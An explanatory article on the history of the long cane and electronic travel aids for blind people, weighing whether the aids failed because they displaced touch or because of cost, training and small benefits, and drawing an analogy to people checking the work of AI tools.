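# Electronic travel aids, the long cane, and AI tools that replace human checking

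## The long cane, electronic travel aids and the checking of AI

The long cane is a light white cane, about as tall as its user's breastbone, that a blind person sweeps from side to side to feel the ground one or two steps ahead. It was developed at a US Army hospital in the 1940s, and most blind travellers who use an aid still use either a long cane or a guide dog. Since about 1960 engineers have also built electronic travel aids, which sense the surroundings by ultrasound, laser, infrared or camera and report them by sound or vibration. Few blind people have adopted these aids, and one explanation, called the displacement explanation, is that they took away the information that the cane gives through touch. Some people take this as a warning that if an artificial intelligence (AI) tool takes over the checking that people now do themselves, they will either ignore the tool or lose the ability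 to check.

### Hoover's technique

Blind people carried sticks for centuries without lessons in how to use them. Russell Williams, a blinded veteran who became chief of blind rehabilitation at the US Veterans Administration, told MIT's *Conference for Mobility Trainers and Technologists* (1968) that he had found no sign, in the histories he had read, of a programme that taught cane travel before the Second World War. The white cane of the 1930s was mainly a signal to drivers. According to American Printing House's *The AER O&M Division Bledsoe Archives*, the president of the Lions Club in Peoria, Illinois, thought of a red-tipped white cane in 1930 so that motorists would recognise a blind person at a crossing. The standard cane was only 36 to 40 inches long (91 to 102 cm).

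Richard Hoover had taught mathematics and coached athletics at the Maryland School for the Blind before the army sent him to Valley Forge General Hospital in Pennsylvania, where soldiers blinded in the war were recovering. He thought that blind people in America got around badly and that nobody had worked out how to teach them. *Where Did Our O&M Techniques Come From?* (Sauerburger, 1996) describes how he blindfolded himself, tried various ways of using a cane, and asked many other people to experiment too. He settled on a metal cane with a plastic tip. According to the American Foundation for the Blind's *The New Breed*, it was six to ten inches longer than the usual wooden cane and about half as thick, and it weighed six or seven ounces (170 to 200 g).

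A traveller using the long cane holds the grip at the middle of the body and turns the wrist, so that the tip swings in a low arc about as wide as the shoulders. As the left foot steps forward, the tip swings to the right and touches the ground where the right foot will land next. As the right foot steps, the tip swings to the left. If the timing is good, each foot comes down on a spot the cane has already touched.

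In *Multi-Point Laser Detection Device for Ground Hazards in Blind Mobility*, Berthe, Bogaert and colleagues (2026) calculated how much warning a 1.30 m cane gives a traveller 1.70 m tall who holds it at 45 degrees. The tip is 1.30 × cos 45°, or about 0.9 m, ahead of the feet, which is roughly 1.3 steps. At a walking speed of one metre per second, the traveller has 0.9 seconds to notice a hazard and stop.

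Hoover's own canes were shorter than this, under 44 inches (112 cm). Instructors at the Veterans Administration hospital in Hines, Illinois, later lengthened them and fitted each cane to its user's height. The same group turned the teaching into a discipline now called orientation and mobility. Orientation means working out where one is relative to one's surroundings, and mobility means moving safely from one place to another. The first graduate programme for instructors opened at Boston College in 1960, according to the American Foundation for the Blind's *Mobility, Key to Independence*.

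The cane had opponents inside the army as well. After Valley Forge, the soldiers went to a training centre at Avon, Connecticut, where the staff took their canes away. For 18 weeks the men found their way around the grounds by memory, echoes and changes in the floor. Williams trained at both places, and Sauerburger credits him with combining what he learned and passing it on to the instructors at Hines.

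### What a traveller can and cannot learn from the cane

Stanley Suterko, one of those instructors, set out the technique's strengths and gaps for the engineers at the MIT conference. His list, with some additions from later work, runs as follows. With a cane, a trained traveller can detect or do these things:

- find obstacles in the path of the feet, such as lamp posts, parking meters and tricycles;
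- find drop-offs, meaning downward changes in the walking surface such as kerbs, stairs and holes;
- tell surfaces apart, for instance cement from gravel or clay;
- hear walls, parked cars and openings from the echo of the tap;
- follow the edge of a path, a wall or a strip of grass, which instructors call shorelining;
- show other people that a blind person is coming.

Emerson Foulke, a psychologist at the University of Louisville, tried to measure how much information about surfaces a cane transmits to the hand. He mounted four grades of sandpaper on blocks and trained five blinded veterans to name each grade by feeling it with a cane tip, then tested them with canes that differed in stiffness and weight. Someone who always told the four grades apart would receive two bits of information per trial, since log₂ 4 = 2. The stiffest cane transmitted 1.26 bits on average and the most flexible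 1.06, and a light cane did slightly better than a heavy one. Foulke presented this as a pilot and urged caution about the differences, but they fit cane users' existing belief that a stiff, light cane carries vibration to the hand better.

Sighted people tend to overlook the echoes a cane makes. *The Technology of Electronic Travel Aids*, a 1986 review from the US National Research Council, describes how a skilled traveller can learn a surprising amount about objects beside the path from the sound of the cane's tip, especially a metal one. Sighted people can also underrate the cane's value as a signal to others. Lindsay Russell, an inventor, spent some thirty hours walking behind a blind student in Boston to test an electronic aid. He noticed that pedestrians who saw the cane and stepped aside prevented far more collisions than his device did.

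Estimates of the cane's reach run from three feet in the 1986 review to 1.2 m in *Technology-assisted white cane* (2018). Beyond that distance, the traveller depends on hearing, smell and memory. The sweep covers only the ground and the space just above it. Suterko said that street signs, low branches and the slanting wires of telephone poles are extremely hard to detect, but that such hazards are rarer than people imagine.

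The cane can miss obstacles even at ground level. In a simulation by Berthe and colleagues, a post 15 cm high and 13 cm wide could stand in the path of the feet without the cane touching it. They also cite recordings of blind people and blindfolded instructors, whose feet often landed outside the area the cane had covered. The cane also doesn't help with reading a sign or finding the name of a shop. Giudice and Legge (2008), in *Blind Navigation and the Role of Technology*, note that neither the cane nor the guide dog provides much information about position and heading.

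### Electronic travel aids

The long cane misses obstacles at head height and those more than a metre away, which gave engineers an obvious problem to work on. Radar and sonar had matured during the war, and the transistor then made portable devices practical. Most inventors chose ultrasound. The device sends out a pulse too high-pitched to hear, and the delay of the echo gives the distance to whatever reflected it. Sound travels slowly enough for the simple circuits of the 1960s to time it, while light was too fast for them.

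The best-known devices are listed below. The dates before 1980 come from *A Comparison of Selected Secondary Electronic Travel Aids* (Penrod, Simmons and colleagues, 2009).

- Sonic Torch (1959): Leslie Kay's hand-held ultrasonic device with an earphone, one of the few whose purpose was to replace the cane.
- Pathsounder (1964): Russell's chest-mounted sonar, which ticks when something is within six feet and beeps within thirty inches.
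- Sonicguide (1966, under an earlier name): Kay's ultrasonic spectacles, with a separate signal for each ear to give direction.
- Laser Cane (1966): Malvern Benjamin's long cane with three laser beams, pointing ahead, down towards drop-offs and up towards overhangs.
- Mowat Sensor (1977): a sonar the size of a small torch that vibrates faster as an object gets nearer.
- UltraCane (2000s): a long cane with ultrasonic sensors and vibrating buttons in its handle.
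- Camera wearables (today): cameras on the body, with neural networks that recognise objects as well as detecting them.

Some of the dates are uncertain. Benjamin told the 1967 conference that his team was still building its first seven laser canes, but Giudice and Legge date the device to the late 1970s.

Designers disagreed from the start about how much a device should report. Russell wanted his Pathsounder to be nearly silent. On an uncrowded pavement a user could walk for many minutes without a signal, and a signal meant only that something was close. Kay's Sonic Torch, by contrast, turned echoes into a continuous sound whose pitch indicated distance and whose timbre varied with the target's texture, so that a practised listener might recognise the object. The latest camera systems also aim to help users recognise objects, but by other means. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (Zandi, Ashrafi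 and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with the older sensors, which could report that something was 80 cm ahead but not what it was.

Mobility instructors classify these aids by whether a blind person can travel safely using only that aid. Those that qualify, such as the long cane and the guide dog, are called primary aids. Secondary aids are safe only when used with a primary one. The Miniguide, a small sonar device that vibrates when an object is in range, is a secondary aid because it cannot detect drop-offs. If it doesn't vibrate, the user could still be at the top of a staircase.

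A primary electronic aid does not have to replace touch. The Laser Cane was itself a cane, so its user could feel the pavement through the tip. Penrod and colleagues treated the electronic aids on sale in 2009 as secondary because the Laser Cane and the UltraCane had both left the market by then. In a 1989 telephone survey of 298 owners of electronic aids, 67% still named the long cane as their primary means of travel, 14% a guide dog and 10% the Laser Cane.

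### Checking the work of an AI tool

Blind travellers check their aids as well as following them. In *Wayfinding with Impaired Vision*, a 2025 interview study, people with guide dogs described using a cane as a separate check that the dog had led them to the right place. They felt for the reception desk or the steps of a train, or tapped a fence to hear its sound.

Checking an AI tool works in a similar way. A doctor who reads scans with software that outlines suspicious spots checks the software by examining the whole scan, including the parts with no outline. A programmer checks code from an AI model by reading it, working out what it would do with unusual input, and running tests. An operator may have to watch an AI agent, a program that carries out a chain of actions such as searching files, sending messages and running commands. The doctor can return to a scan later, but the operator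 has to notice a wrong step soon enough to stop it, because a deleted file may be impossible to recover.

These people share a checking skill, the ability to find errors in a result or a situation without help from the tool they are checking. Asking the same model whether its answer is correct does not exercise that skill. Nor does a doctor exercise it by having a colleague look at the scan, although the colleague may catch the error.

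Three things can go wrong between a person and a tool of this kind. One is disuse, which means ignoring or switching off a tool that could have helped. A doctor who has seen too many false alarms may stop looking at the software's outlines and miss a tumour it had marked.

Over-reliance means accepting the tool's output, or its silence, when one's own check would have caught an error. The doctor sees a scan on which the tool has outlined nothing, passes it as healthy and misses a tumour that a careful reading would have found. A traveller who left the cane at home and trusted a silent Miniguide near a staircase would make the same mistake.

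Deskilling is the loss of a skill that a person once had, because a tool has removed the practice that kept it up. It is slower than over-reliance, which can happen on the first day, to an expert whose skill is intact. A deskilled doctor would read scans worse than before even with the software switched off and while trying to be careful. The word does not fit a trainee who never learned to read scans unaided, though the trainee's employer may end up with the same problem.

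### The argument in three claims

With these terms in place, the argument from the cane to AI comes down to three claims:

1. Blind travellers abandoned the electronic aids that replaced the cane.
2. They abandoned those aids because the aids displaced touch.
3. AI tools that displace people's checking skills will therefore suffer disuse, or will erode those skills.

Each of these claims is disputed. The first applies to few aids, because designers meant most electronic travel aids to work alongside a cane or a guide dog, as Giudice and Legge stress. Yet the 1986 review found that no aid of any kind had reached a broad market. The claim about touch gives one possible cause, but others include price, training and the small size of the benefit.

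Extending the argument to AI raises further difficulties. Disuse of a tool works against deskilling, since a doctor who ignores the software keeps practising, while one who relies on it may not. A prediction that allows for both needs to specify when to expect each, or almost any outcome will seem to confirm it. People also disagree about whether losing a checking skill matters if the tool checks better than the person did. The prediction about AI doesn't depend on the history of the cane, since studies of doctors or programmers could support it even if the story about touch turned out to be wrong.

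## The view that the aids failed because they replaced touch

The view that the aids failed because they replaced touch fits Leslie Kay's Sonic Torch better than any other device. It was one of the few aids meant to replace the cane. Kay, who had worked on underwater sonar for the British Navy, began adapting sonar for blind pedestrians at the University of Birmingham in the late 1950s. The result was a plastic box shaped like a flashlight. According to *The Technology of Electronic Travel Aids*, it had gone out of production by 1986.

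### Kay's Sonic Torch

Kay took his method from bats, whose calls sweep across a wide range of frequencies. The Torch sent out ultrasound that swept through the band from 40 to 80 kHz, all of it too high for people to hear. While the sound travelled to an object and back, the outgoing sweep moved on to a new frequency, so the echo no longer matched it. A circuit multiplied the two signals together, which produces a tone at the difference between their frequencies. If the sweep changes by *k* hertz per second, the object is *d* metres away and sound travels at *c* (about 340 metres per second), the frequency of the tone is

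f = k × 2d / c

An object twice as far away gave a tone twice as high. A brick wall gave a fairly pure tone, while a bush gave a mixture of tones because its leaves and twigs lay at slightly different distances.

The user received all of this information as sound, so someone who carried the Torch instead of the cane had to listen for kerbs, stairs and broken paving.

*Kay Ultra "Torch"*, a museum record from the American Printing House for the Blind, repeats L. W. Farmer's account of what went wrong with the Torch. Many people tested it and a British firm made it on a moderate scale, but it was imperfect as a primary aid. When people kept the cane and used the Torch as a secondary aid, it took up their free hand. Only its weakness as a primary aid fits the view that the aids failed because they replaced touch, because a cane user holding a Torch could still feel the ground but had no hand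 left for a door or a shopping bag.

Kay did not always present the Torch as a substitute for the cane. In *Electronic Aid For Blind Approved* (1966), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, he described it more as a way of sensing the surroundings than as a direct aid to mobility like the dog or the cane. He thought it could become a direct aid, but only after a great deal of training. He may have lowered his claims because of the first trials, which were over by then.

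Alfred Leonard, a psychologist then working in Cambridge, ran those trials with a colleague in 1962. At Worcester College for the Blind, a boarding school, they trained eight boys with the Torch and eight similar boys without it. The boys hardly ever used canes. Seven of the eight who had the Torch rated it 8 or 9 out of 10, and they were sorry to give it back after more than eight weeks. But the boys without it improved more on the obstacle courses, and the boys with it sometimes took two or three times as long.

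Leonard then offered the Torch to eleven men aged 37 to 73 at a home for war-blinded servicemen near Brighton. Most were used to walking with a stick. After three weeks of training and five weeks on their own, two men still had the device, and one of them preferred his cane. Another man had made good progress before he fell ill and had to stop. He said he would have carried on with the Torch but liked the stick better, because it gave him more direct information about the things he was about to meet.

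This roughly fits the displacement explanation. People who already travelled by touch gave up the Torch, while people who travelled by ear liked it. Leonard and his colleague drew the same contrast, and thought the men wanted direct contact with their surroundings while the boys felt no such need. But the men were also older, several were ill, they had less reason to travel alone, and the devices often broke down. Because the groups differed in so many ways, the trial can't show that touch explains their different reactions.

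### Sounds that an electronic aid can cover up

A cane provides echoes from its tip as well as touch. The 1986 review describes these echoes as a powerful incentive for skilled blind travellers to avoid electronic aids. An aid would have to add a great deal to be worth carrying for someone who can already hear a wall or a doorway from a tap of the cane. The review also notes that such skilled listeners are not typical of blind people, so this reason applies more to them than to the many less skilled travellers.

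An aid that reports by sound can hide the echoes, an effect known as masking. A person has trouble hearing a faint sound when a louder one of similar pitch reaches the ear at the same moment. When a cane taps the pavement two metres from a wall, the echo travels four metres and arrives about 12 milliseconds after the tap, much quieter than the tap itself. A Torch user heard a tone in one ear for as long as the beam was hitting something, so they might have had no silence in which to hear the echo.

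Some blind people can hear fine detail in echoes. In experiments at Florida State University in the early 1960s, two blind people listened to their own voices and tongue-clicks echoing off discs a foot across and a foot away. They could tell velvet from denim 86.5% of the time but could not tell glass from metal. Earlier writers had supposed that some blind people sensed obstacles through the skin of the face. Liddle, in *Cane Travel*, concluded from the studies up to the 1960s that hearing was both necessary and sufficient for this ability.

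Traffic noise also helps people with a long cane walk straight. Tony Heyes, who spent 17 years as a researcher at the Blind Mobility Research Unit in Nottingham, explains in *Electronic Travel Aids* that they cannot keep to a straight line without some outside cue. Those with good hearing walk parallel to the traffic or listen to the echo of their cane and footsteps along a wall. Those with poorer hearing have to drag the cane along a kerb or an edge. An aid that covers the sound of the traffic could therefore cause its user to veer off course even while it reports every obstacle correctly.

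Masking, in which an aid's sounds cover echoes, extends the argument to aids used alongside the cane. But this is a different argument from displacement, because the user loses sound rather than touch. There is also less evidence for masking than its frequent mention suggests. The 1986 review says only that sound displays may mask echoes, and forty years later Berthe and colleagues still describe masking as a risk, without measuring it.

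One survey even suggests the opposite. In the early 1970s Kay sent questionnaires to 94 users of his sonic spectacles. Masking should do the most harm at busy street crossings, yet 68% of the long-cane users who answered thought they crossed better with the spectacles, and 7% thought they crossed worse. Kay was asking about his own invention, and most of the instructors he surveyed thought the spectacles could help only a little with such crossings. Still, if masking had been severe, more users should have noticed it.

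Designers could also avoid the problem by using vibration. The Mowat Sensor vibrated in the hand and left the ears free, but it didn't reach a broad market either. Vibration still takes attention, as any signal does. One mobility instructor interviewed for *Wayfinding with Impaired Vision* worried that signals from a device might distract or annoy clients as yet another cue to follow. In a virtual-reality experiment reported in *The Cost of Knowing*, obstacle alerts slowed down people using canes with added sensors.

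### Leonard's whispered words

After the trials of the Torch, Leonard founded the Nottingham unit where Heyes later worked. Heyes credits him with a simple experiment that changed how the unit thought about electronic aids. Leonard walked just behind a blind person using a long cane and whispered information. A mediocre performance with the cane became smooth, graceful and safe, and Leonard found that very little information was enough.

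Many early inventors tried to replace canes and dogs by giving blind people a picture of the world through another sense. Leonard concluded from his whispering and from tests of existing devices that an aid should instead supplement the cane or dog. He thought it should deliver a few relevant facts without interfering with the information its user was already gathering. He also wanted people to judge an aid by how much it improved its user's travel rather than by how much it reported.

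Heyes gives no figures for the experiment and doesn't say how many people Leonard followed, how he scored their walking or whether anyone else repeated the test. Heyes also had an interest in the result, because he went on to invent the Sonic Pathfinder, a head-mounted aid based on Leonard's advice.

Even if we accept its results, the experiment supports only part of the displacement explanation. Leonard never took the cane away, so he could not have learned how much worse a traveller would do without it. He showed that a cane user had room to improve and that a few words could supply the missing information. That counts against the idea that a skilled traveller already gets everything worth knowing from the cane.

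Leonard, the sighted psychologist who acted as the aid, could see a parked bicycle, judge whether the cane was about to touch it anyway, and speak only if it wasn't. A sonar of the 1960s couldn't make that distinction, so it would have signalled the bicycle either way, along with the wall and every passer-by. The experiment therefore gives designers a target, but it doesn't show that a machine of the time could have reached it.

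Some people still wanted to do without the cane despite Leonard's advice. Heyes thought this wish persisted in many engineering departments, and some blind people share it. In *Navigating in a connected world*, Lee describes losing his sight and, in 2014, helping to fund an ultrasonic wristband that he hoped would give him back his independence without a cane.

### A cane with no tip

Bleau, Paré and colleagues (2021), in *Blindness and the Reliability of Downwards Sensors to Avoid Obstacles*, tested whether an infrared beam pointed at the ground was reliable enough to replace the cane's tip. They used the EyeCane, a hand-held device that weighs about 100 grams. It sends out a narrow beam and vibrates in the palm, more strongly as an object in the beam gets closer. They were following up an earlier team's suggestion that the EyeCane could serve as a primary aid if it had an extra sensor pointing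 at the ground.

The participants were ten people blind from birth or soon after, nine who had lost their sight later, and ten sighted people in blindfolds. The blind participants were all expert cane users. Training took about 15 minutes for most people. They learned to aim the beam at the floor ahead, which produced a constant weak vibration, and to swing it from side to side much like a cane. A change in the vibration meant a change in the floor or something standing on it.

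They then walked down a corridor 21 m long and 2.4 m wide, twelve times each, with six obstacles in a different arrangement every time. The obstacles were of four kinds, all made of cardboard and foam:

- a door frame that filled the width of the corridor and had an opening of 71 cm;
- a cube, roughly knee-high at 61 cm;
- a post 10 cm thick and 1.45 m tall;
- a step, which was a bar 15 cm high and 15 cm deep lying right across the corridor.

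The table gives the average share of each obstacle that the participants detected, and the share that they walked into.

| Obstacle | Detected: early blind | Detected: late blind | Detected: sighted, blindfolded | Hit: early blind | Hit: late blind | Hit: sighted, blindfolded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door frame | 97% | 95% | 92% | 6% | 9% | 34% |
| Cube | 56% | 43% | 51% | 17% | 23% | 23% |
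| Post | 32% | 26% | 33% | 15% | 19% | 18% |
| Step | 35% | 16% | 29% | 68% | 80% | 78% |

Participants hit the step far more often than any other obstacle, although they detected posts about as rarely. The corridor was 2.4 m wide, so most people who failed to detect a post would happen to walk past it, but nobody could walk round the step. In all three groups, the share of steps that people hit was close to the share they had failed to detect, so they had trouble mainly with noticing the step and much less with getting over it. Bleau and colleagues attribute this to the signal, because the top of a low step is only slightly nearer to the hand than the floor is, and the difference in vibration was very faint.

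Haste doesn't explain the misses. The early-blind group took an average of 155 seconds to cover the 21 m, or about 14 cm per second, and the blindfolded group took 305 seconds, or about 7 cm per second. They spent part of that time identifying the obstacles, but both groups still moved far more slowly than people normally walk.

Bleau and colleagues concluded that the EyeCane could not replace the cane and would work better as an attachment to it. They doubted that an EyeCane user could match a cane user even after years of practice, because the device never touches the ground. That is a reasonable expectation, but they did not test it, since no group walked the corridor with a cane. The study shows that one beam detects low steps poorly, but not how much better a cane would have done on the same course.

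There are other reasons for caution. Participants had only fifteen minutes with the new device, while the blind participants had used a cane for years, and the experiment lasted only three hours. The EyeCane tested had one sensor instead of the three that the earlier team had proposed. The foam step rose from the floor, so the experiment did not test whether participants could find a drop-off, which is more dangerous. Participants had no chance to keep the device or give it up, so the study cannot show why people abandon electronic aids. Bleau and colleagues blame training, cost and poor portability for the low use of earlier aids.

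### How much the tip has to touch the ground

Another set of experiments measured how much contact with the ground helps cane users. Kim, Wall Emerson and Curtis asked 32 adults with visual impairments to find drop-offs with a long cane, and compared two techniques. In Hoover's two-point touch technique, the tip is in the air between touches. *Touch technique with your long cane*, from the British charity Guide Dogs, advises users to lift the tip no more than two or three inches at the middle of the arc. In the constant contact technique, the tip stays on the ground and slides or rolls from side to side.

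People detected 78.3% of the drop-offs with constant contact and 62.1% with two-point touch. The researchers calculated that, for people to detect a drop-off half the time, it had to be 1.65 inches (4.2 cm) deep with constant contact and 2.91 inches (7.4 cm) deep with two-point touch.

A cane tip that spends part of each swing in the air can pass over the start of a drop-off. *Walking in Step* explains that a traveller who uses two-point touch and swings the cane out of time with the feet may step over an edge before discovering that the tip has gone over it. This may partly explain why the less experienced users gained more from constant contact. The difference between the techniques was 26.2 percentage points for them and 12.9 for the more experienced users.

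The kind of tip mattered much less. The researchers gave constant contact a roller tip that people thought was worse for finding drop-offs, and gave two-point touch a tip that people thought was better. People still detected 76.7% of the drop-offs with constant contact, compared with 61.8% with two-point touch. Younger people detected more drop-offs than older people (72.8% compared with 60.9%), and people who had lost their sight early in life detected more than those who had lost it later (78.0% compared with 65.5%).

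These results are better evidence for the importance of touch than the EyeCane study. Both techniques use a cane, and they differ mainly in how much of the time the tip is on the ground. With more contact, people detected more of the drop-offs, including shallower ones.

The cane probably does much better than the EyeCane on low steps, but the two studies can't be used to determine how much better. EyeCane users detected between 16% and 35% of steps 15 cm high, while cane users found half of the drop-offs that were only a third to half as deep. However, the EyeCane experiment used a step up and the cane experiment a step down. The cane users also had long practice with their tool and only had to find drop-offs, while the EyeCane users had to deal with four kinds of obstacle.

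The same figures also suggest that touch is not close to perfect, since the cane users missed more than a fifth of the drop-offs even with the better technique. Some of the missed drop-offs must have been shallow, and an ordinary kerb, at about 17 cm according to Berthe and colleagues, is well above both thresholds. They add that some kerbs are as low as 10 cm and can still cause a fall.

### What the cane misses on the ground

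The objection to the displacement explanation is that the cane itself misses hazards in this way, so losing its information may matter less than the explanation implies. Berthe and colleagues show geometrically why these misses happen.

The traveller in their example holds a 130 cm cane at 45 degrees, so any point on the cane is as far behind the tip as it is above the ground. A post 15 cm high can touch the cane only within 15 cm of the tip, measured along the ground. If the post is farther behind the tip than that, the shaft swings over it.

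The tip also leaves wide gaps between sweeps. The traveller in the example takes 70 cm steps and swings the cane across the body once per step. The tip therefore crosses the middle of the path every 70 cm, but reaches each edge only every second step, or every 140 cm. Near the middle, the cane is unlikely to miss a box like the 61 cm cube in the EyeCane study, which would fill most of the gap. It could more easily miss a 15 cm post, which would leave most of the gap open.

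Holes are even harder to detect, because only the tip of the cane can find them. In the simulation, a hole 30 cm across could lie where the traveller's toe pushed off even with perfect cane timing, which real travellers rarely manage.

The cane also gives little warning when it does find something. Its tip is 90 cm ahead of the feet, which gives a traveller walking at one metre per second 0.9 seconds of warning. If the traveller needs half a second to notice the signal and begin to stop, 40 cm remain, which is less than one step. *Tom Pouce III, an Electronic White Cane for Blind People* assumes the same length of cane and a slightly faster walk of 1.08 m per second, which cuts the warning to about 0.85 seconds. Berthe and colleagues point out that a distracted person may not stop in time at the top of a staircase.

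Blind travellers put up with the cane's incomplete information. The displacement explanation could still be right, because a device that replaces the cane has to do at least as well near the feet, and the EyeCane's beam found few of the low steps that people trip on. Electronic aids are good at finding things further away or higher up, which is a reason to carry one along with the cane. The cane also has other uses, such as helping its user keep their balance, which an infrared beam can't do.

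The geometry weakens the bolder claim that no sensor could ever supply what the cane's tip supplies. Berthe and colleagues built a device with four laser beams that strike the ground between 1.15 and 2.10 m ahead of the feet. When the nearest beam passes over the edge of a kerb 10 cm high, it travels about 17 cm further before it meets the road, and the furthest beam travels about 27 cm further. The device can measure both changes. In their simulation, either a beam or the cane always found the 15 cm post when it stood in the traveller's path. The furthest beam gives about two seconds of warning, compared with 0.9 seconds from the cane. Their trials with blind people are only preliminary, but they suggest that the EyeCane did badly partly because it had a single beam and a faint signal, and that a better sensor might close some of the gap.

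Berthe and colleagues nevertheless put their lasers in the handle of a white cane, so that the tip stays on the ground. Most designers had long since chosen to add to the cane rather than replace it. Kay himself followed the Torch with the Sonicguide, which APH's *The AER O&M Division Bledsoe Archives* describes as a secondary aid for use with a cane or a dog. GDP Research, which makes the Miniguide, likewise tells users in *The Miniguide mobility aid* to keep their cane or dog. People who used these devices as intended lost nothing that they felt through the cane, so if they gave the devices up, the loss of touch cannot be the reason.

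## The view that cost, training and small benefits explain the failure

Most electronic travel aids left the cane in the user's hand, but blind people still took up very few of them. Supporters of the rival explanation take this as evidence that the aids cost too much, took too long to learn and added too little to what a cane user could already find out. A sensible cane user would turn down an expensive device with a small benefit even if it never got in the way of the cane.

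A 1989 telephone survey of 298 users of electronic aids, by Blasch, Long and Griffin-Shirley, supports this view. Nearly all relied mainly on a long cane, a dog or the Laser Cane, and Penrod and colleagues report that another 6% relied on a human guide, for a total of 97%. So at most 3% travelled mainly with an electronic aid that lacked a cane's tactile feedback.

The survey also showed that people were more likely to use an aid if it was simple and convenient. This fits the idea that training and effort put people off. But an aid may be convenient because it doesn't interfere with the cane, so the finding also fits the displacement explanation.

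### The reasons given in 1986

In *The Technology of Electronic Travel Aids*, a working group of the National Research Council gave eight reasons why so few people had taken up the aids:

- No single aid supplied all the information a traveller needs about obstacles, the walking surface, landmarks and direction.
- The aids on sale cost between $300 and $3,000, or roughly $900 to $9,000 in today's money.
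- Most aids only supplemented the cane or the dog, and people disagreed about whether the extra information was worth the money and the training.
- Sound signals could mask echoes and other useful sounds.
- People resisted the training that the more complex aids required.
- Most aids were conspicuous, and many were awkward to take off or switch off.
- Systems for finding one's way, such as signs that transmit a spoken message, would be very expensive to install on a large scale.
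- Researchers had had little success in showing that the aids improved anyone's travel.

Loss of touch is not among the eight.

Several of these reasons reinforce each other. Someone thinking of buying an aid in 1986 had to weigh a high price and a course of training against a benefit that nobody had managed to measure. The group judged travel by its grace and comfort as well as its safety and independence, and a device strapped to the chest might prevent a few collisions but still make its wearer feel stared at.

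The working group called its reasons "speculations" and did not try to work out which mattered most. In National Academies Press' *Summary and Highlights*, the opening chapter of the same report, the group wrote that information on the use of electronic aids was not available, and it asked for surveys to find out why people did not use them.

Electronic canes still cost much more than white canes. According to *Why is creating electronic canes for the blind so hard?*, a report by the Philadelphia radio station WHYY, a standard white cane typically costs $20 to $60, while electronic canes cost from $100 to more than $1,000. Inventors have come up with over a hundred electronic canes in about fifty years. But price can't be the whole explanation, because Leonard supplied both the Sonic Torch and the training in his trial with war-blinded men, and nine of the eleven still didn't keep it.

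### Users who stopped and makers who stopped

An aid can have few users because hardly anyone bought it, because its owners gave it up, or because its maker stopped selling it. The displacement explanation applies mainly to owners who gave up their aids, since they are the ones who could have noticed that something was missing.

Nobody seems to have a sound figure for how many owners stopped using their electronic aids. The 1986 working group had none. The 1989 survey covered people who used the aids, so it is a poor guide to how many others had stopped. *The Cost of Knowing* describes the adoption of canes with added sensors as a "universal failure" and lists price, weight, reliability and several other causes, but gives no count either.

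Recent surveys include too few owners to fill the gap. Soltani, Schofield and colleagues (2025), in *User-Centered Insights into Assistive Navigation Technologies for Individuals with Visual Impairment*, questioned 19 people, nearly all of whom had light perception at most. Only two had tried a newer navigation aid other than a phone. One of them, who had rated a device that gave vibrating signals 3 out of 5, said they stopped using it because it was no longer available to them.

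Makers also withdrew two of the best-known aids from sale. Penrod and colleagues report that the Laser Cane went off the market after its inventor, Malvern Benjamin, died, and the UltraCane when its maker, Sound Foresight, went out of business in 2007. Poor sales may have contributed, but neither event shows that owners had become dissatisfied.

The UltraCane seems to have come back. Pittet, Villar Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of electronic travel aids for the blind and visually impaired*, list it among today's smart canes and name Sound Foresight Technology as its maker. Other aids have disappeared in the meantime, including the Sunu Band, which vibrated on the wrist, and the BuzzClip, a small ultrasonic sensor that clips onto a cane or clothing. The BuzzClip's maker discontinued it while Pittet and colleagues were still studying it.

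Such withdrawals are likely because there are few possible customers. Penrod and colleagues cite a 1990 survey in which 109,000 Americans used a white cane as their main mobility device. If one in twenty of them bought an aid that lasted five years, its maker would sell about 1,100 a year and would have to pay for development, repairs and training from those sales. Kürşat Ceylan, a blind entrepreneur who led the development of a smart cane called WeWALK, told WHYY that big companies do not see much profit in the field.

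A small market can therefore keep prices high and drive makers out of business even if owners like their aids. It may also deter new buyers, who have reason to wonder whether anyone will be around to repair the device.

### Trials of an aid used together with a cane

The small benefit is the easiest of these reasons to test, because researchers can ask the same people to walk a route with the cane alone and then with the cane and an electronic aid.

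Penrod and colleagues tested the Miniguide and the K Sonar with five blind adults, all skilled cane users. Users either fixed the K Sonar, a later device by Leslie Kay, to the cane or kept it separate. Each person had about five hours of lessons and up to ten days to get used to an aid, then had to find four out of five test obstacles to qualify. The course ran round a city block, past trees, poles and parking meters. The researchers added plastic-pipe obstacles, which they moved between walks.

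Four of the five people found 2 to 15 more obstacles with each aid than with the cane alone, out of 32 possible encounters. The fifth person did worse with the K Sonar on the cane, finding only 6, apparently because of hurrying. The aids also slowed people down. The five walks took 41.6 minutes in total with the cane alone and 55.5 minutes, a third longer, with the separate K Sonar. Penrod and colleagues saw no "significant" overall increase in time, but a third longer is a lot for someone who walks to work every day.

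The trial's scoring also favoured the aids. It counted an error when a person walked past a parking meter without noticing or touching it, although this did no harm. The trial therefore measured how much people knew about their surroundings more than how safely they travelled. Everyone also walked the course with the cane alone first, so they knew the block better when they tried the aids.

Pittet and colleagues compared two newer devices, the BuzzClip and NOA, in a 28 m corridor. The obstacles were cardboard boxes on the floor and foam rolls at waist and head height. The 13 participants were blind or partially sighted and aged 25 to 85. The BuzzClip weighs about 50 g and vibrates. NOA is a 1.3 kg harness worn on the shoulders, with three cameras and software that detects obstacles and plays sounds that seem to come from the obstacles' locations.

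Participants bumped into obstacles 1.6 times on average with NOA, compared with 2.9 times with the cane alone. The BuzzClip brought no improvement. Twelve of the thirteen participants preferred NOA and one wanted neither device, though eight complained about NOA's size or weight. One member of the research team works for the company that makes NOA.

Three other trials used a similar comparison:

- *The Cost of Knowing* describes an experiment in which six visually impaired people walked a 7 m course with six cardboard boxes on the floor. Virtual-reality trackers followed the cane, and its handle vibrated when it pointed at a box further off.
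- *Are electronic white canes better than traditional canes?* (2020) compared an ultrasonic cane with a plain one. Ten of its participants were visually impaired.
- Gogate, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of the Effectiveness of Smart Vision Glasses*, tested 29 blind students in India. The students' glasses had a camera and a laser range sensor, and described obstacles in speech.

The table gives the average number of collisions per person with the cane alone and with both the cane and the aid. Routes and counting methods differed between rows, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

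| Aid used with the cane | People | Collisions, cane alone | Collisions, cane and aid | Change in walking speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOA | 13 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 12% slower |
| BuzzClip | 13 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 16% slower |
| Vibrating handle, alerts for any box it pointed at | 6 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 7% slower |
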